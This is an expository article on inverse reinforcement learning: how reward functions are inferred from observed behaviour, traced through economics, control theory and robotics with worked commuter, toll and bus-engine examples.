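# Inverse reinforcement learning as a way to explain human decisions from behavioural data

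## The problem of inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, is pursuing from a record of what it did. An analyst supplies the record and a description of the setting in which the agent acted, and obtains a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much the agent gains or loses there. The method is called inverse because it reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a programmer usually writes the reward function and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

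The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They saw two uses for it, teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Economists had already been doing something very similar with people. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields and find that both aim to infer preferences from the choices people make over time. Such preferences are of practical interest to transport planners. Before introducing a bridge toll, for example, officials would like to know how drivers weigh time against money.

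### One commuter and four roads

A driver can take three routes from home to work, each lasting 20 minutes. One follows the highway all the way. The other two cross a bridge to a junction, which takes 12 minutes, and then follow either North Street or South Street for another 8. A driver who cares only about time has no reason to favour any of the three, so a steady habit suggests that something else affects the choice, perhaps a dislike of the bridge or a mistaken belief about how long the crossing takes.

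Most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) describes decision-making as a Markov decision process, a model of choices that follow one another. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines this process by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor.

The state is the driver's location, which can be home, the junction or work. It must also include anything else that affects what can happen next. If traffic depends on the hour, "at home at seven" and "at home at eight" are different states. An action is a road out of the current state, and the driver has two actions at home and two at the junction. A transition probability, $P(s' \mid s,a)$, is the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. On a road map these are mostly ones and zeros. For example, the bridge always leads to the junction.

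The reward $r(s,a)$ is what the driver gains or loses by taking action $a$ in state $s$. If each minute of driving counts as −1, the bridge is worth −12 and each street −8. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 per road, the bridge followed by a street counts as −12 + 0.9 × (−8) = −19.2 instead of −20. Discounting matters most for decisions whose rewards are spread over months or years. For a single trip to a fixed destination, researchers modelling route choice usually set $\gamma$ to 1, so that every minute counts fully.

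A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the highway" is a policy, and so is "take the bridge, then toss a coin between the streets". The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total future reward that a driver can expect from state $s$ when following policy $\pi$. If the driver dislikes the bridge as much as three extra minutes of driving, the bridge carries a reward of −15. Starting from home, always taking the highway has a value of −20, always taking the bridge has a value of −23, and tossing a coin between the two has a value of −21.5.

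Comparing routes one by one is easy with three of them. On a real network there are far too many to list, as Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, explain. The way round this is the Bellman equation, which breaks the whole trip into single steps:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

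In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus the value of the state that action leads to. The equation holds because, from any point on a best route, the rest of that route is a best way to continue. The calculation runs backwards from the destination, work, which has a value of 0. The junction has a value of −8 by either street. At home, the driver who dislikes the bridge compares −20 for the highway with −15 − 8 = −23 for the route through the junction, and takes the highway.

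The sum over $s'$ matters when the driver cannot be sure where an action will lead. Suppose a driver does not dislike the bridge, but on one morning in ten a jam makes both streets take 18 minutes. The jammed junction is then a separate state, with a value of −18. Choosing the bridge is worth −12 + 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × (−18) = −21, one minute worse than the highway, so this driver also avoids the bridge, but because of the possible jam rather than any dislike of it.

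### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to derive behaviour from rewards. Its inputs are the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and reward function, and its output is a policy. Navigation software solves a forward problem whenever it finds the quickest route across town.

The inverse problem is to infer rewards from behaviour. Observed behaviour, usually a set of trajectories, replaces the reward function as an input, and the other inputs stay the same. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as home, bridge, junction, North Street, work. Arora and Doshi define the output as the reward function that best explains the record. The basic version of the problem assumes that the analyst knows the transition probabilities and that the trajectories contain no recording errors, which is a strong assumption for traces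 from a phone.

Analysts often avoid looking for a separate number for every road. They describe each road by features, such as its length in minutes, its toll or whether it crosses water, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the $i$-th of $k$ features and $w_i$ is its weight, which the analyst has to find. For the driver who dislikes the bridge, the analyst hopes to find a weight of −1 on minutes and −3 on bridges. The informative part is their ratio, which means that one crossing is as bad as three minutes. If the features include a toll, a similar ratio gives how much a driver would pay to save a minute, which planners call the value of time.

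Most algorithms search for the weights by repeating two steps, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) outlines. They adjust the reward function, then compute the best policy under it, until the result settles. Solving the inverse problem therefore means solving the forward problem many times, which takes little computation for four roads but a great deal for a whole city. The search also needs a rule for choosing among answers, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any record, because it makes all routes equally good.

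### Policies, rewards and beliefs

An analyst with a driver's recorded trajectories may want to infer the driver's policy, the driver's reward function, or the beliefs about the roads that the driver acted on.

Of the things that might be inferred from behaviour, the policy can be inferred most directly from the data. Imitation learning aims to recover it. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats this as an ordinary problem of predicting which action the driver took in a given state, and makes no assumption about goals. Researchers often class IRL as a branch of imitation learning too, since a recovered reward function yields a policy. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) does so, but distinguishes IRL as an attempt to explain why the behaviour occurred, while other methods aim to replicate it.

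Rewards and beliefs are harder to separate, because behaviour depends on both. Two drivers might take the highway every morning to avoid a bridge, one because he dislikes it and the other because she wrongly believes that crossing it takes 20 minutes. Their trajectories are identical, but a road sign showing the true crossing time would remove the misinformed driver's reason for avoiding the bridge and make no difference to the driver who dislikes it.

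Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that a goal and a world model, meaning a picture of what leads to what, together determine a policy. IRL infers the goal from the policy and the world model. Richens and colleagues instead infer the world model from the policy and the goal. They prove that this is possible for agents that can reach goals of several steps with a limited failure rate, and impossible for agents that are good only at goals one step away. Their procedure involves giving the agent many different goals and observing what it does, which researchers can't do with people such as commuters.

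With people, the analyst usually has to assume either the beliefs or the rewards in order to infer the other. Economists commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and attribute the remaining pattern to preferences. Occasionally the reward is clear enough to assume instead. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that servers want to win the game. The researchers could then use the direction of the serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

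Factors other than false beliefs can look like preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) considers a traveller who does not take a toll road. The traveller may mind the price, have to drop a child at school by a fixed time, lack a vehicle, or not know enough about the options. The GPS record may also have a gap, or the road may have been congested. An unrestricted reward function can represent any of these six explanations as a preference. Tran and colleagues therefore model the environment, the traveller's objective, the choice process and the data recording as separate layers. An analyst who models a missing connection between two roads as a strong dislike, rather than as part of the environment, will misread the traveller even if every predicted route is correct.

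### Why a reward counts as an explanation

Suppose a year of records shows the driver on the highway every morning. A table of action frequencies would show that the driver always takes the highway from home, but it would have no data for the junction, which the driver never reached. It therefore could not be used to predict what the driver would do there if the highway closed. An analyst who knows the driver's reward function, with its weights of −1 and −3, can predict that the driver will cross the bridge and take either street. The analyst can also predict responses to smaller changes. If roadworks slow the highway to 22 minutes, the driver will stay on it, because the bridge route is as bad as a 23-minute drive. At 25 minutes, the driver will switch. The reward function also makes it possible to calculate that closing the highway would harm this driver as much as adding three minutes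 to each trip, which counts of past choices do not show.

Gammelli and colleagues make the same argument with a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert's turns has no example to follow at an intersection the expert never visited, but one that has learned the expert's preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can apply it anywhere. Errors also build up with copying, because one small mistake takes the robot somewhere the demonstrations did not cover, where it is likely to make a worse one.

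Economists make a similar distinction between reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour, and structural models, which recover the preferences behind it. A reduced-form model can forecast the effect of a change if similar changes have happened often enough in the past. Rawat and Rust give the Danish tax on new cars as a case where they have not, because it has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to calculate what owners would do under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off while increasing revenue and cutting carbon dioxide emissions. These results come from a model and depend on the assumption that the estimated preferences would stay the same if the tax changed.

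A reward function is also usually more compact than a policy. Ng and Russell, quoted by Rawat and Rust, called it "a much more parsimonious description of behavior". The saving is small with four roads but grows with the network. In a city with 10,000 junctions and three exits from each, a table of action frequencies needs 20,000 independent numbers for each destination. A reward function with five features needs five weights, whatever the destination. It is this compact only if the analyst chooses few features. Rawat and Rust report that researchers working with Google Maps trips estimated a route preference function with 360 million parameters. Such a function may forecast well, but nobody can interpret it as they would a statement like "a crossing is as bad as three minutes".

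The claim to explain therefore depends mostly on what happens when conditions change. The driver's weights must stay the same when the roads change, and the analyst must have inferred the right weights to begin with. Reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) focuses on this problem. Tran and colleagues warn planners that a reward function that reproduces today's routes may not give a credible forecast for a toll or a closure.

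### How purposeful the behaviour has to be

All of this assumes that the driver is trying to achieve something. The strictest version of this assumption, which Arora and Doshi describe as the usual one, is that the agent follows an optimal policy. But people in the same recorded situation do different things, which, as Rawat and Rust point out, a model in which everyone takes the single best action cannot explain. They also observe that a chess program able to beat every human player is fair evidence that people are not perfect optimisers. A looser assumption is that people choose with some randomness, but pick better options more often than worse ones.

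*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how closely a system's behaviour fits a goal. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what the system does. In the paper's example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The method compares models of a mouse that wants cheese, ranging from entirely random to entirely reliable, and picks the one that best predicts the actual mouse. That model gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

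A mouse that always walked away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure concerns prediction and the mouse's moves are just as predictable from where the cheese is. The score also depends on which goal the analyst has in mind, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that it is always zero for an outcome that the agent's choices cannot affect. Similarly, the commuter's four roads all take 20 minutes, so the driver's choices never change the length of the trip. The analyst could not learn from even a perfect record of a thousand mornings how much a minute matters to this driver, and would need to observe mornings when the routes take different times, for example because of roadworks.

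## Origins in economics, control theory and robotics

Economists began inferring preferences from choices in the 1930s. Control engineers posed a similar problem in the 1960s, and computer scientists took it up around 2000, largely because they wanted to teach machines by demonstration.

### Purchases and bus engines

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that relied only on purchases, without measuring satisfaction. Economists now call its central idea revealed preference. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought. To be consistent, she must not later buy the second basket when she can afford the first.

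Suppose bread costs $1 and coffee costs $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two loaves and four bags of coffee. She could have bought four loaves and two bags for $8. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on four loaves and two bags, although her earlier basket would now cost only $8. If she always prefers more to less, no fixed set of preferences explains both purchases.

Sydney Afriat extended this check in 1967 to any finite list of purchases. On occasion $t$ the shopper faces prices $p_t$ and buys basket $x_t$. The analyst looks for a utility $U_t$ for each basket and a positive number $\lambda_t$, the value of an extra dollar on that occasion, so that every pair of occasions satisfies

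$$U_s \le U_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$$

In words, basket $s$ can have a higher utility than basket $t$ only if $s$ would have cost more than $t$ when the shopper bought $t$. Afriat proved that some utility function accounts for all the purchases if and only if such numbers exist. The shopper above fails this test because, each time she shopped, her other basket would have cost $2 less than the one she bought. Each basket would therefore need a lower utility than the other.

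Afriat's result turned a question about motives into a list of inequalities that a computer can check. Without the requirement that $\lambda_t$ be positive, the analyst could explain any record by assuming that the shopper is indifferent to everything. The same trivial answer was later a problem in IRL. Many utility functions usually fit a record that passes the test.

Samuelson and Afriat treated each purchase as separate from the others, but many decisions affect later ones. A bus engine that isn't replaced this month, for example, will be more worn next month. In 1987, John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Rust used ten years of monthly records for 104 buses. The state in his model was the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles, and each month Zurcher could keep the engine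 or replace it. Running costs rose with mileage and included the passengers' goodwill lost when a bus broke down. Replacing the engine had a fixed cost and reset the mileage to zero.

Rust searched for the costs that made Zurcher's actual decisions most probable. For each guess at the costs, he solved the forward problem to find how a manager facing them would behave. Zurcher sometimes treated buses with the same mileage differently, so Rust assumed he also responded to things the records left out. Rawat and Rust describe the study as extending Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices to choices made over time.

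Rust estimated that each further 5,000 miles raised a bus's monthly running cost by roughly one four-thousandth of the cost of replacing its engine, or about $2 if a replacement costs $8,000. This result depends on how far ahead Zurcher looked. Rust set the monthly discount factor at 0.9999 because he could not estimate it precisely from the data. When he assumed instead that Zurcher ignored the future, running costs had to rise more than 20 times as fast to account for the same replacements, since a manager who thinks only of this month will not replace an engine unless it pays off at once. This version also fitted the data less well.

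Once Rust had estimated the costs, including some not recorded in any accounts, he could calculate how many engines the company would replace if the price of engines changed.

### Kalman's inverse problem

Engineers who design an automatic controller usually begin with a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed, and work out the controller that minimises it. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman inverted the problem by asking for which cost functions a given controller is optimal. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, credit Kalman with first proposing the IRL problem.

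A simplified case is a person balancing a broom on one hand. Let $x$ be the broom's tilt and $u$ the correction that the person makes. Left alone, the broom falls further at a speed of $a$ times its tilt, so that

$$\dot{x}=ax+u$$

The person corrects in proportion to the tilt, with $u=-kx$. Suppose that the person's cost at each moment is $qx^2+u^2$, where $q$ is how much tilt matters compared with effort. The observed correction can then be optimal only if

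$$q=k^2-2ak$$

With $a=1$ and $k=3$, $q$ is 3, so tilt matters three times as much as effort. With $k=1.5$ the broom still stays up, but $q$ is −0.75, which would mean that the person prefers the broom to tilt. No sensible cost function of this form explains a correction of that strength.

Kalman showed that, for linear systems with a single control and quadratic costs, a stable controller is optimal for some cost function exactly when its feedback does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. Like Afriat, he could therefore show that some behaviour fits no goal of the permitted kind, but he also dealt with actions that change what happens next, which Afriat had not. He assumed that the analyst knows the controller exactly, which is reasonable for a machine but seldom possible for a person. Rawat and Rust report that Mombaur and colleagues in 2010 and Berret and colleagues in 2011 adapted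 the approach to complex biological movement. Both groups used computers to try one cost function after another, solving the whole control problem for each, much as Rust had done for bus engines.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

According to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers write, Stuart Russell was the first to state the problem in artificial intelligence, in 1998. He observed that the reward functions of people and animals are not directly visible. Discovering them was one of Ng and Russell's two motives in 2000, since a scientist modelling how animals learn needs to know what they find rewarding. Teaching slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. A biologist can guess that a bee values nectar, but has to observe many flights to find out how much farther the bee will fly for it. Psychologists later applied a similar idea, inverse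 planning, to how people work out one another's goals.

Most early work in robotics aimed to teach machines by demonstration rather than to explain behaviour. The two aims require different standards of success, because a biologist studying bees needs their actual reward function, whereas an engineer can use any reward function that produces good behaviour.

Ng and Russell began by describing every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. They let rewards depend only on the state, so that $R$ is a column of unknown numbers, one per state. Let action 1 stand for whatever the observed policy does in each state. $P_1$ is the table of transition probabilities under that action, and $P_a$ is the table for another action $a$. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. The observed policy is optimal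 exactly when every alternative $a$ satisfies

$$(P_1-P_a)(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

in every state, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The product $(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R$ is the value function of the observed policy. Multiplying it by $P_1-P_a$ compares the states that the observed action leads to with those that the alternative leads to. The condition therefore means that the agent could never gain by departing from its policy once and then going back to it.

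The reward of zero everywhere, which fits any record, satisfies this condition too, because it makes the left-hand side zero. So does any reward that is the same in every state. To choose a more informative answer, Ng and Russell proposed a linear program, which is a standard kind of problem in which a computer maximises a quantity subject to linear inequalities:

$$\max_R\ \sum_s \min_{a\ne 1}\Big[\big(P_1(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R\Big]-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$$

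Here $P_1(s)$ and $P_a(s)$ are the rows of the tables for state $s$. The solution must satisfy the optimality condition, and no reward may be larger in magnitude than a limit $R_{\max}$. The first sum is the margin, the amount by which the observed action beats the next best one, added up over all states. Without the limit, the program could increase the margin indefinitely by scaling up all the rewards. The second sum penalises large rewards and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours reward functions that are zero in all but a few states.

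Suppose that a driver can take a highway, a bridge or a tunnel each day and always takes the highway. The state is the road in use, and the three unknown rewards are $R_H$, $R_B$ and $R_T$. The optimality condition then requires only that $R_H$ be at least as large as the other two. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the program maximises

$$3\big[R_H-\max(R_B,R_T)\big]-\lambda\big(|R_H|+|R_B|+|R_T|\big)$$

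When $\lambda$ is below 1.5, the solution is 1 for the highway and −1 for each of the others. When $\lambda$ is between 1.5 and 3, the solution is 1 for the highway and 0 for the others. Above 3, all three rewards are zero again. The driver's behaviour is the same in each case, so whether the driver seems to dislike the bridge or not to care about it depends on the analyst's choice of $\lambda$.

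Ng and Russell presented the margin and the penalty as natural rules of thumb, not as facts about the agent. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 that the method amounts to assuming in advance that most rewards are close to zero. That assumption may suit a robot with a single target, but it is harder to justify for a commuter, who may care a little about many things.

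Komanduru and Honorio study the case where the analyst must estimate the transition probabilities from data. If some reward function makes the observed policy strictly better than the alternatives, a number of observations roughly proportional to the square of the number of states is enough to find a reward function that makes the policy optimal. If the policy can at best tie with an alternative, no finite number of observations guarantees finding one. Even when the guarantee holds, the reward function found may not be the agent's own.

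### Apprenticeship learning

The linear program requires the complete policy, including what the agent would do in states it has never visited. Ng and Russell also gave an algorithm that uses only trajectories, and Abbeel and Ng (2004) developed this approach further in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example was highway driving, where a driver balances speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and many other factors. They doubted that they could write down the right weights for these factors, even though both could drive. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and aimed to perform as well as an expert without necessarily finding the expert's weights.

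Their method relies on discounted feature totals. For a policy $\pi$ and features $\phi$, these are

$$\mu(\pi)=E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

This is a list with one entry per feature, giving how much of that feature the agent can expect to accumulate, with later amounts counting for less. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature totals, $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If a program's totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$, and the weights have a length of at most 1, then

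$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\ \le\ \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

This holds for all such weights, including the expert's true ones, so nobody needs to know what they are.

Suppose the commuter with the 20-minute routes takes the highway on seven mornings in ten and the bridge on the other three. The average trip involves 20 minutes of driving and 0.3 bridge crossings. A program that chooses the bridge at random three times in ten has the same averages. If a minute is worth −1 and a crossing −3, the commuter and the program both score −20.9 per trip. If the commuter enjoys the bridge and a crossing is worth +2, they both score −19.4. The program does as well as the commuter in either case, so we can't tell from its success whether the commuter likes the bridge.

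Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for matching totals as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is no larger than $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

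The algorithm stops when no permitted weights make the expert better than every policy in the collection by more than $\varepsilon$. At least one policy is therefore nearly as good as the expert under the true weights. The designer can look through the policies and choose one, or have the program pick one at random before each trip, with probabilities that bring its average totals within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Each policy in this mixture may be optimal for different weights, so the designer may not have a single reward function that could describe the expert's preferences.

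Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. With five features, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, their formula gives about 4,600 demonstrations for a 90 per cent chance that the learned policy comes within one unit of the expert's total reward, which can be at most ten. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and the method often needs far less data.

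The first test of apprenticeship learning used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried a reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Apprenticeship learning needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance than a program that copied the expert's action in squares where it had seen the expert act and moved at random elsewhere.

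The Indian Institute of Science lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the second test, a driving simulation. The car travelled at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic, on a road with three lanes and a shoulder on each side. The features recorded which lane or shoulder the car was in and how close it was to the nearest car in its lane. Abbeel and Ng demonstrated several driving styles for about two minutes each. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and shoulders and preferred the right-hand lane, while the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. Another driver stayed in the right-hand lane and went off the road to avoid hitting anyone.

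The program learned to imitate each style, including the nasty one, which would have been difficult with a reward function written in advance for good driving. Abbeel and Ng judged the results partly by watching the simulated car, and chose among the learned policies by inspection. The test therefore showed that a few minutes of driving can be enough to reproduce a recognisable style. It did not test whether the learned weights matched the demonstrator's, and the theory did not guarantee that they would.

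The guarantee also depends on the units of measurement. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, noted that the designer must know the correct scale of every feature. If driving time is measured in hours instead of minutes, a six-minute difference shrinks from 6 to 0.1, and the algorithm may treat it as negligible even though the driver does not. They proposed adjusting the reward function until the resulting policy chooses the same actions as the expert, instead of comparing totals. In two artificial tests, this was more reliable than some earlier methods.

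### Maximum margin planning and helicopter flight

Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich introduced maximum margin planning in 2006. Ng and Russell had asked for the observed behaviour to beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Ratliff and colleagues asked for a larger margin over alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. A route that departs from the driver's at one junction may score almost as well, but one that goes through a different part of town should score much worse. In the IISc lecture's version, adapted here to feature weights, the method solves

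$$\min_{w,\xi}\ \|w\|^2+\lambda\xi\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_E\ \ge\ w\cdot\mu(\pi)+L(\pi)-\xi\ \text{ for every policy }\pi$$

The loss $L(\pi)$ measures how much a policy differs from the demonstration, for example by counting the states in which their actions differ. The slack $\xi$ lets the demonstration fall short of the required margin, with a penalty set by $\lambda$. Keeping the weights small prevents the method from meeting the margin by making every reward larger.

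The computer can use an ordinary route planner to find the alternative that comes closest to beating the demonstration, adjust the weights and repeat, so it does not need to check the enormous number of possible policies. Ratliff and colleagues applied this to overhead images of terrain. Their planner learned from example paths either to follow roads or to stay under tree cover, and could then plan similar paths on new terrain.

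In work presented in 2006, Abbeel, Adam Coates, Morgan Quigley and Ng used ideas from apprenticeship learning to fly a model helicopter through aerobatic manoeuvres. They first used data from a human pilot's flights to model how the helicopter responds to the controls. They then needed a reward function that balanced errors in position, speed and orientation against abrupt use of the controls. The apprenticeship algorithm's intermediate weights for this function were often unsafe to fly, so the researchers adjusted the weights by hand after each round, concentrating on the features in which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. The helicopter then performed flips, rolls and two kinds of fast sideways circle.

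This was a striking engineering success, but it gives little evidence about what the pilot was trying to achieve, since the researchers chose weights that made the helicopter fly well. Coates, Abbeel and Ng later treated several imperfect flights as noisy attempts at one ideal manoeuvre, and the helicopter learned to fly it better than the pilot had.

### Why margins fail on noisy human data

Margin methods work best when the demonstrator is consistent and one course of action is clearly best. Everyday behaviour seldom meets either condition. The commuter in the earlier example uses the highway on seven mornings in ten and the bridge on three. Suppose the advantage of the highway over the bridge is $d$. If every trip has to be optimal, $d$ must be at least 0 to explain the highway mornings and at most 0 to explain the bridge mornings. Only $d=0$ satisfies both requirements, so the commuter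 appears to have no preference. If the chosen route also has to be better by a margin of 1 each time, no value of $d$ works.

Slack makes the problem solvable but does not give a much better answer. With a separate slack for each trip and a loss of 1 for a wrong route, maximum margin planning minimises the total shortfall over the ten mornings:

$$7\max(0,\,1-d)+3\max(0,\,1+d)$$

As long as the penalty on large weights is small, the minimum is at $d=1$. It would also be there if the commuter took the highway on six mornings or on nine, but it would jump to $d=-1$ if the commuter took it on only four. The estimate therefore shows which road the commuter uses more often but not how strong the preference is, and it leads to the prediction that the commuter will take the highway every day. A planner needs to know the strength of the preference to estimate how many drivers a toll would divert.

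The commuter's varied choices need not be mistakes. Rawat and Rust, following later work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, point out that features inevitably omit things the demonstrator cared about. On the three bridge mornings, the commuter may have heard about an accident on the highway or wanted to stop at a shop. A margin method has to treat each of these trips either as evidence against the highway or as a violation absorbed by the slack.

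Barnes and colleagues compared the methods on trips recorded by Google Maps in nine metropolitan areas. They describe maximum margin planning as needing little computation, because it uses only a standard route finder, but not robust to real-world noise. When the reward was a simple weighted sum of road features, a margin method predicted 42.4 per cent of car routes exactly, slightly fewer than the 42.7 per cent predicted by a hand-designed formula based on travel time and penalties. Two methods that assign probabilities to actions each predicted about 45.2 per cent. With a much more flexible reward function, the margin method came closer to these two, predicting 48.5 per cent compared with their 49.0 and 49.2 per cent.

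Matching feature totals avoids the need for a clear winner, but as Ziebart and colleagues note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, many different patterns of behaviour can have the same totals. A commuter who always leaves the bridge by North Street has the same totals as one who always takes South Street, if the two streets have identical features. Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing between such patterns. Ziebart and colleagues supplied one by giving every possible route a probability, with better routes more likely than worse ones, and tested it on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

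## How a model of noisy choice links rewards to behaviour

Once every route has a probability, an analyst can compare reward functions by their likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded choices under each function. For the commuter who takes the highway on seven mornings in ten and the bridge on three, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the ten choices.

A perfect optimiser choosing between two roads would use both only if they were equally rewarding. Under any other reward function, one road has a probability of zero, and so does any record that includes trips on both. Almost every reward function therefore has a likelihood of zero, even those that are nearly right, and a single unusual trip in a year of records is enough to cause this.

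Adjusting the reward function little by little does not help much in fitting behavioural data if the model assumes that people choose optimally. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that an optimal agent typically uses only one action in each state, and that this action does not change smoothly with the reward. Most small adjustments therefore leave every predicted choice the same, but occasionally one reverses some of them completely. An analyst needs a model in which choice probabilities change gradually with the reward, so that a slight improvement to a road, for example, attracts slightly more drivers.

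### From unobserved tastes to the softmax rule

Economists build a model of noisy choice by adding to each action's reward a shock that the driver knows and the analyst does not. The driver's full reward for an action is then $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ stands for everything missing from the records. The driver always picks the action with the highest full reward, so the choices look random only to the analyst.

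To turn this into probabilities, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the shocks. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, also called the type 1 extreme value distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer right tail. Apart from a constant shared by all actions, the probability that a shock is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x/\sigma})$, where the scale $\sigma$ sets how much the shocks vary.

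Let $Q(a)$ be the part of an action's value that the analyst can calculate. For a single choice, this is just its reward. Action $a$ wins if its total value is some number $u$ and every other action's total is below $u$. Multiplying the probabilities of these independent events and adding up over all possible values of $u$ gives

$$\pi(a)=\int\frac{1}{\sigma}\,e^{-(u-Q(a))/\sigma}\exp\Big(-e^{-u/\sigma}\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\sigma}\Big)\,du=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\sigma}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\sigma}}$$

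This is the softmax rule, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies with the multinomial logit model that Daniel McFadden developed for single choices. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, the driver almost always takes the action with the highest $Q$. When $\sigma$ is very large, all actions are about equally likely. McFadden also proved a converse, that if independent shocks with a common distribution always lead to softmax choices, that distribution must be Gumbel. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) extends this result to sequences of choices.

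The rule makes the strength of a preference measurable. The ratio of two actions' probabilities, or the odds, depends only on the difference between their values:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\frac{Q(a)-Q(b)}{\sigma}$$

With $\sigma$ set to 1, seven highway mornings and three bridge mornings mean the highway is better by log(7/3), or 0.85. The advantage would be 0.41 with six highway mornings out of ten and 2.20 with nine. The margin method gave the same answer in all three cases.

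Researchers use the Gumbel distribution more because it gives this simple formula than because of evidence about drivers. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive, but note that alternatives such as the normal distribution require much more computation because they do not give such a formula.

### Two tolls and the value of time

Suppose that a toll road saves 10 minutes. When the toll is $2, 60 of 100 drivers pay it, and when it is $4, 45 of 100 do. Let $w_t$ be the value of saving a minute and $w_c$ the cost of spending a dollar, both measured with $\sigma$ set to 1. The two log-odds equations are

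$$10w_t-2w_c=\log\frac{60}{40}=0.41$$

$$10w_t-4w_c=\log\frac{45}{55}=-0.20$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $2w_c=0.61$, so a dollar has a weight of about 0.30. Putting this back into either equation gives a minute a weight of about 0.10. A minute is therefore worth about a third of a dollar, or $20 an hour.

The analyst can now predict responses to tolls that nobody has charged. At $3, about 53 of 100 drivers would pay, and at $6 about 31 would. However, the estimated value of time is sensitive to the observed choices. If 50 drivers had paid the $4 toll instead of 45, the estimate would have been $24 an hour.

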